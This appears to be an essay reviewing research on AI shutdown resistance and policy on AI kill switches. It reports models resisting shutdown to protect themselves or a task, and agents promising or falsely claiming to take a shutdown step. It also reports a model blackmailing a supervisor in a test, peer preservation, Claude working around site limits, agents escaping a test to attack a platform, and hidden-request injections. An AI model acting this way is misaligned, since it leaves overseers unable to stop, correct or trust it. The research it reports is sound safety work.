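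A model that produces these results might be protecting itself, trying to finish its task, or unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a July 2025 attempt to distinguish these explanations. The company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as failing to comply if it did anything before accepting the shutdown.

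| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with a shutdown notice partway through | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
| The same, but stating that shutdown outranks the task and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the task | 100% |

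The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. The team did not test GPT-5 or Grok 4, so the result doesn't cover the model that had resisted most. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 shutdowns.

The team concluded that the original test mostly measured confusion about priorities. Gemini's written reasoning supports this: in 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. The researchers still saw a danger of accidents, because users can't foresee every conflict between their instructions, but they found little evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals.

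Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | If the model protects itself | If it wants to finish the task | If its instructions are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order comes after the task | It still resists | It complies | It complies |
| The instructions rank shutdown above the task | It resists if the motive is strong enough | It resists if the motive is strong enough | It complies |
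| Deletion replaces a temporary pause | It resists more | No change, if the task is lost either way | No change |
| Someone else can finish the task | It still resists | It resists less | Little change |

Gemini complied fully when the shutdown came after the task and under threat of deletion, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. This result doesn't show whether resistance during a task comes from a motive to finish or from conflicting instructions, because moving the shutdown to the end removes both the unfinished work and the conflict. Clearly ranking the instructions doesn't separate these explanations either, since the ranking could work by outweighing the model's motive to finish.

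A commenter on the DeepMind post made this second point. He thought the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them, but gave priority to following explicit instructions. He doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful act that helps with some goal. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown either to finish a particular task or because training taught it to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the first reason was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the theory predicts the first, and that a system would act on it more widely as it noticed more tasks to which it applied.

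Both are partly right. Russell's coffee robot has no survival instinct either, and it has no reason to protect its off switch once it has delivered the coffee. Trying to finish a task therefore shows an instrumental incentive, even if it is poor evidence of a wish to survive. But a motive that disappears after one clear sentence is much weaker than that of Russell's robot, whose only goal is coffee.

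### Stop orders in the middle of real work

Maths problems are a poor substitute for the work people give to agents. *ShutdownMod* turns existing records of such work into shutdown tests. The researchers cut off each recording, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue from there. They used 50 tasks from each of two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

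It may be unclear to an agent who sent an order to stop. The researchers therefore signed the request and let the model check the signature before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse. They counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the task as noncompliance.

On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. These rates are far lower than those in the maths tests, but the models had a direct order and a way to confirm it.

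The researchers also tried the requests as plain text, with no signature to check. In another test, they hid a request in a file or query result that the agent would read, as an attacker might. The right response in that test was to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Disobeyed a request it could check | Disobeyed a plain-text request | Obeyed a hidden request |
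|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all plain-text requests, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones, so anyone able to edit a file it reads could stop it. Claude Fable 5 was suspicious of both kinds. It disobeyed almost a quarter of the genuine plain-text requests but obeyed every genuine request it could verify. Giving a model like this a way to authenticate the operator makes it stop more reliably than a stronger instruction to obey does.

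In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and found it valid. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the model gave an explanation that put the task first. On SWE-bench, the request that models disobeyed most often was a warning that they had nearly used up their token budget, the amount of text they may process, and must stop. Kimi took it as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

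If models carry on in order to finish, failures should become more common towards the end of a task. On SWE-bench they did, rising from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% near the end, partly because fewer responses there put the task first or described it as nearly finished. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it objected less often that the request looked suspicious. In 18.5% of the failures in developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, so not every failure was resistance.

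### Decisions about the model's own future

A person may also let an agent decide whether it should be restricted or switched off. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 142 such scenarios. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds that its dose checks are faulty and that reporting the fault will get it switched off permanently. A simulated human leaves the decision to the agent and then says nothing more. Another language model judges the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules check the record of its actions for the necessary step.

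The agents resisted in 26% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the human didn't get the outcome they needed. The resistance rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues call all such behaviour self-preservation, whatever the reason for it, so the overall rate doesn't show why the agents resisted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had disobeyed only about 1% of the stop orders it could check, so a model that reliably obeys orders may still choose badly when someone leaves the choice to it. The two tests also differ in other ways, as the basic scenarios in *SurvAIval* combine eight pressures to resist, including permanent deletion and a promise that nobody will review what the agent did.

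The definition of resistance is broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a resistance rate of 61%, but in 43% of the cases counted as resistance, it handed the decision back to the human. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. Many people would want an agent to hand back a decision about its own future.

To find out what the agents were protecting, the researchers lowered one pressure at a time in 12 of the scenarios. With all eight pressures in place, agents blocked the necessary outcome in 24% of episodes. When they faced a restricted mode instead of deletion, this fell to 12%. Agents resisted and mentioned their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still resisted and mentioned the task in 12%. When the researchers instead told the agents that the work would get done without them, mentions of the task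 roughly halved and mentions of their own fate didn't change. These results are consistent with agents protecting both themselves and the task.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear its cost.

| Decision | First version | Resisted | Second version | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label data for a deception detector | It will monitor the agent itself | 21% | It will monitor another agent or an employee | 7% |
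| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% | The score changes nothing | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a free clinic's only notes | 54% | It holds no such notes | 10% |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | The rule removes an ordinary tool | 64% | The rule removes the agent | 51% |

The first two pairs suggest that some agents were protecting themselves. In the third pair, concern for the clinic raised resistance far more, although the agent could have dealt with the problem by telling the human about the notes. In the last pair, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, and the difference could be due to chance.

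These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where a threat to wipe Gemini 2.5 Pro made no difference. One likely reason is that the DeepMind instructions left the model nothing to decide. Results also vary across other studies that Zhang and colleagues review. In the original maths tests, a warning that the model would never run again modestly increased interference among models that already interfered. In another study, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut.

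Agents prevented shutdown less often when it was the default. They resisted slightly more often when the shutdown step would go ahead unless they blocked it (35% of the time) than when they had to carry it out themselves (30%). But when they resisted, they stopped the default step less than half the time, compared with 82% for the step they had to carry out. Many agents that would leave a task undone did not cancel one that was already scheduled.

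A human who read only the conversation would have missed much of the resistance. In 35% of the cases, the agent promised to take the step but never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it.

Models may also act to keep other models running, a behavior that University of California researchers have studied as "peer preservation" (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that models may have learned this from human writing or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. In *SurvAIval*, when agents resisted shutting down a related agent, such as their own assistant, they intervened directly in 70% of cases, compared with 19% of all cases of resistance. A company that uses one AI system to stop another therefore has to test both.

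### Steering a small model towards stopping

Instructions and defaults leave the model itself unchanged. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to change a small model's answers by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model read short scenarios and answered either KEEP (leave a process running) or STOP (accept its shutdown).

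The method has three steps:

1. A separate program estimates whether the scenario is about a shutdown. If not, it leaves the model alone.
2. If the model prefers KEEP, the program shifts its activations in the direction that should make STOP more likely. Davaripour found this direction by calculating how small changes in the activations affected the gap between the two answers.
3. The program tries five strengths, from weakest to strongest, and keeps the first that changes the answer to STOP without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. If none works, it keeps the original answer.

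Davaripour tested the method on scenarios he had not used to develop it, presenting each one twice with the answers in opposite orders. Before steering, the model preferred STOP in 76 of the 192 presentations of shutdown scenarios, and after steering it did so in 78. Two more answers changed in a smaller validation set. Steering changed no answers in scenarios unrelated to shutdown.

The effect is even smaller than the four changed answers suggest. In each case, the model already preferred STOP when the answers came in the other order, so steering may have corrected its sensitivity to answer order rather than changed its preference about the shutdown. The method also gets up to five attempts at each answer, and Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would give another method the same number. All four changes involved shutting down the model itself, not another process. The study measured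 only which answer the model preferred, so it is an early demonstration of a technique, not yet a way to make an agent stop.

### Recognising a test, and acting outside one

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and sometimes tried to blackmail him. Zhang and colleagues report that it did so in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original tests, but good results on a published test are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use once developers have worked on that test.

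Models that recognize a test don't always behave better. In at least 95% of the *SurvAIval* episodes where researchers could read their reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote that the scenario was probably a test, but they still resisted in 29% and 48% of those episodes, respectively. When researchers told agents that they were being evaluated, resistance fell only from 68% to 60%.

Researchers can also make tests harder to recognise. In *ShutdownMod*, two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave the benchmark tasks average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98. Developers' sessions with a stop request scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from real use. The failure rate in these sessions was between those on the two benchmarks, so resistance did not rise sharply when the test was harder to recognise.

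Incidents give evidence of what agents do when nobody is deliberately testing whether they stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites and servers, some run by American government agencies. It sorts these actions into four categories. In two, Claude worked around a restriction or limit instead of stopping. The other two are running commands through a flaw in a server's software and submitting a sensitive form. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

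In these two categories, Claude treated a limit as an obstacle to its task, much as some models treated a shutdown notice in the maths tests. This resembles looking for another way to do a task after a user denies a request, which developers often want an agent to do. The categories don't show how often this happened or that Claude would have disobeyed a person who told it to stop. In a separate review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had kept to the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. Both reports are more consistent with excessive focus on the task than with an effort to avoid shutdown.

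### Which incentives the tests reach

The theory of the stop button covers more than disobeying an order, and the experiments reach some of its predictions much better than others.

| Incentive in theory | Closest experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on in order to finish a task | The maths tests and *ShutdownMod* | Tasks where carrying on would do great harm |
| Keep people from giving the order | *SurvAIval*, where agents argue against the step | Long-term influence on people who can answer back |
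| Provoke the order | None of these | Whether a system that gained from shutdown would cause trouble to get it |
| Build helpers that nobody can stop | *SurvAIval*, where agents protect related agents | Whether an agent would design its helpers that way |
| Protect a goal learned in training | *SurvAIval*, where some agents protect themselves | Which goal, if any, lies behind this |

The second row is a serious gap. An agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would get a perfect score in *ShutdownMod*, because the test begins when the request arrives. In *SurvAIval*, the human stops responding after handing over the decision, so an agent can argue but can't learn which arguments work. Cullen and colleagues came closer to the theory by giving a small Llama model a chance to influence its overseer, but the model chose from a list of options.

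None of these experiments tests for provocation, in which a system that values shutdown too highly tries to get itself ordered to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests, but it was following text that looked like an order. To test for provocation, researchers would have to give a model a reason to prefer shutdown and a way to bring it about.

In theory, a model that is reluctant to interfere during a small task can still do so when more is at stake. The comparison involving the clinic's notes comes closest to testing this, since resistance rose from 10% to 54% when deletion would destroy something valuable. But it covers only two cases, so it doesn't show how resistance would grow if the stakes kept rising, or whether the model would still obey a clear order. These tests are even further from answering Thorstad's question about catastrophe, because carrying on would not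 have caused one in any of them.

Most of the tests give the model its goal in the prompt. A model that obeys a stop order while fixing someone else's software might behave differently if the order threatened a goal it had acquired in training. *ShutdownMod* suggests testing models deliberately given bad goals, as well as models told to choose their own. It also suggests placing the shutdown mechanism where the agent can reach it during ordinary work, so that a test could catch the agent interfering with the mechanism before it is told to stop.

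## Who can stop a deployed system, and by what means

In the shutdown tests, the model received the order and could either follow it or not. Operators of a real system don't have to rely on its compliance, because they can also cut off what it needs to run. But a popular model runs on many machines at once, and an agent built on it may use tools and accounts that belong to other companies. Stopping the system can therefore require action from several organisations, each of which controls only part of it.

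### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible stops by level, from the chips and buildings that power a system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to stop the system and may be neither its developer nor its owner. Each level also includes both narrow and broad stops.

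| What the stop cuts off | Narrow version | Broad version | Who would usually control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The company that runs the model |
| The agent's credentials | Revoke one agent's passwords and keys | Halt every agent on a company's account | The business using the agent, or its software supplier |
| Network connections | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | Network and cloud companies |
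| Computing hardware | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power to a data centre | The operator of the data centre |

A narrow stop suits an incident with a known source. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can suspend his account without affecting other customers. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, and Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a serious incident can justify the extra disruption. Before ordering any stop, officials would have to identify the incident's source, the least disruptive stop that would end it, who controls that stop, and how to check that it has worked.

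Identifying whose agents need to be stopped can take days. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, a study by law professor Perez (2026), Hugging Face halted the attack before anyone knew where it came from. OpenAI took another four days to identify the attackers as its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it could not have told OpenAI which agents to switch off.

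Some companies sell kill switches that work by withholding an agent's credentials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* explains that such a switch sits outside the model's reasoning, so the agent can't ignore or disable it as it might an instruction to stop. But the switch can withhold only the credentials it manages, so an agent that has found another password may still be able to use that password.

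Having several ways to stop a system adds protection only if they fail for different reasons. If they all depend on knowing where the agent is running, and nobody knows this in 5% of incidents, they will all fail together in at least 5% of incidents.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, thinks stopping a system locally is technically trivial. "You literally unplug a cable," he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. He calls stopping one globally almost impossible, though he believes local stops could have been enough for the incidents so far.

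### A signal that has to keep arriving

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a keep-alive signal from the authorities every minute. Holtman proposed something similar for a single agent. If the signal is blocked, a system that depends on a keep-alive signal stops, while one that waits for a stop signal keeps running.

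| What goes wrong | With a stop signal | With a keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | The chip keeps running | The chip halts, whether or not it should |
| The sender breaks down | Nobody can order a stop | Every chip halts |
| Somebody forges messages | An attacker can halt useful systems | A dangerous system can keep running |
| The AI system moves to an unknown machine | Nobody knows where to send the order | It halts, if the new machine's chips need the signal too |
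| Nobody notices the harm | The system keeps running | The system keeps running if permission goes out automatically |

The main advantage of a keep-alive signal is that people can stop a system without finding every copy of it. A system also gains nothing by cutting its own connection. The drawback is that a lost message can cause a needless shutdown. At one message per chip per minute, a data centre with 10,000 chips needs 14.4 million messages a day. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, the data centre will have about 14 needless halts a day.

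Designers could have a chip halt only at the third missed message. If losses are independent, this would almost eliminate needless halts. But a sender outage of a few minutes would still halt every chip at once, and a deliberate stop would take up to three minutes. Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, so it could have finished the deletion before its permission ran out.

An abrupt halt can also be dangerous. Perez points out that suddenly stopping a chemical plant can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. A chip that controls machinery would need a safe state to fall back on. Somebody also still has to decide when to withhold permission. If a person had to approve every message, they would soon approve nearly all of them, much as Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts.

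In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need a valid licence to run. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip, or a system could move to chips without it. Another proposal from that year would have had a regulator renew each chip's licence periodically. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that this would give hackers a tempting target and let repressive governments shut down projects they dislike. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists limiting the connections between chips as a less drastic control for data centres.

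### An American stop without a stopping law

The United States has no general law for halting an AI system in operation, but its government has already caused one such halt. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

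Perez writes that the government cited a way around the models' safeguards but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to counter the demonstrated method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

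### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such a process. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the "awkward" use of export law as reasons for the bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only to companies that meet both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold, although press accounts differ on whether both are required. A "covered technology" is an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that spent $300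 million on computing and earned $400 million from the resulting system would therefore fall outside the bill.

Read literally, the revenue test could also exempt a new model in its first calendar year on sale, since it would have earned nothing the year before. That exemption might not apply if successive versions count as the same technology. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so it could close this gap. The bill exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

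Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

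| Covered incident | Does it require actual damage? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
| The system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

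Only the second kind has a damage threshold, so the department wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. Loss of control is a very broad category, and many ordinary faults could look like the pursuit of an unintended goal, although the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident. Reporting may be the weaker point, because a company would have up to 15 days to tell the department about an incident.

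The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which could leave out the attack that helped to prompt it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. But the bill still wouldn't cover a model the company used only internally, since it applies to systems offered to others.

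A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

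For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the $20 million fine is about 15 times what its system earns in a day. A company whose system earns $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day from it, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by switching the system off. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

In late November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ends.

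### Europe, California and Britain

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

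The Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. But Perez finds that these provisions don't settle who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. A stop button also meets only one of the conditions for oversight that Sterz and colleagues identified, and the person overseeing the system must also know enough to use it.

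California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues group the order with three bills in Congress as recent proposals. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In a survey dated 4 October, Perez still describes the states' AI laws as requiring reporting, assessment or disclosure without giving anyone the power to interrupt a system.

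British politicians proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems used in one, during an AI emergency. In early September 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

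A week later, the government rejected a kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's report, in which the Cabinet Office says that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is a good objection to relying on a national switch against a dangerous foreign model, but a much weaker one to Sobel's amendment, which would also cover an agent running in a British data centre, where cutting the power would stop it.

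The government has since moved towards inspection and emergency planning. The minister for AI said on 12 October that officials were developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises a new government clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Such powers could give officials better evidence for ordering a stop, but they are not the emergency switch that Sobel proposed.

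### Authority and evidence

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional problem sound like an engineering one. A law on stopping AI systems has to settle what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. In the June dispute, Anthropic had the technical means to cut off access but contested the government's evidence and the process behind the order.

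Of the 40 AI laws, standards and other governance documents that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to preserve or when the system may resume. The American bill would do somewhat better than most, since it specifies who gives the order and requires the company to preserve the model and its operating records, but it sets no conditions for restarting the system.

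Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories classify reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents.

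The sample comes from a public database of harms, so it can't show how often people stop a system before it causes harm. The results for agents also qualify Perez's main argument, because clearer authority won't help much where there is no working switch. His proposals cover both authority and working switches. He wants a duty to keep a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, a public emergency power over data centres and other infrastructure, and access for regulators to the evidence they need. He also wants backup channels and plans for repairing the damage in case the stop fails.

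Developers have also written rules for their models. Microsoft's draft code of conduct of September 2026 requires its models to accept shutdown. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, Claude may express disagreement but should not undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it. These rules address the model's willingness to stop, but they don't commit the company to shutting it down or ensure that a shutdown would reach every copy. Perez compared the safety frameworks of the leading developers and found none that provides for halting a model already running.

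### Why an owner may not press

People can find it hard to press a stop button even when the button is simple. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, although the danger was visible and they didn't need permission. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

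The owner of an AI system usually has a less obvious danger to judge and much more to lose by stopping. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose stopping costs the owner C, and carrying on has a probability p of causing harm H, of which the owner would bear a share s. Considering only its own losses, the owner stops when:

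p × s × H > C

If stopping a system costs $10 million and there is a 2% chance of $1 billion in harm, the expected harm is $20 million, so stopping is worthwhile for society. But an owner that would bear only 30% of the harm expects to lose $6 million by carrying on, which is less than the cost of stopping, so it keeps the system running. It would stop only if the chance of harm were above 3.3%, although stopping is worthwhile for society at anything above 1%. Making the owner liable for more of the harm would narrow this gap, as would making stops cheaper, for instance by keeping an earlier version ready to take over.

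Owners also have to estimate p, often quickly, and Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Monitoring can help, but Axios reports that when Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, they missed 20 of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in every run. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An official who can order a stop has less reason to worry about the company's revenue, but usually knows even less than the owners do about what the system is doing.

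OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. Under the procedure it introduced after the Hugging Face attack, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, an agent can still act for up to 30 minutes after an alert, and staff under pressure to keep a service running may be too quick to call an alarm false.
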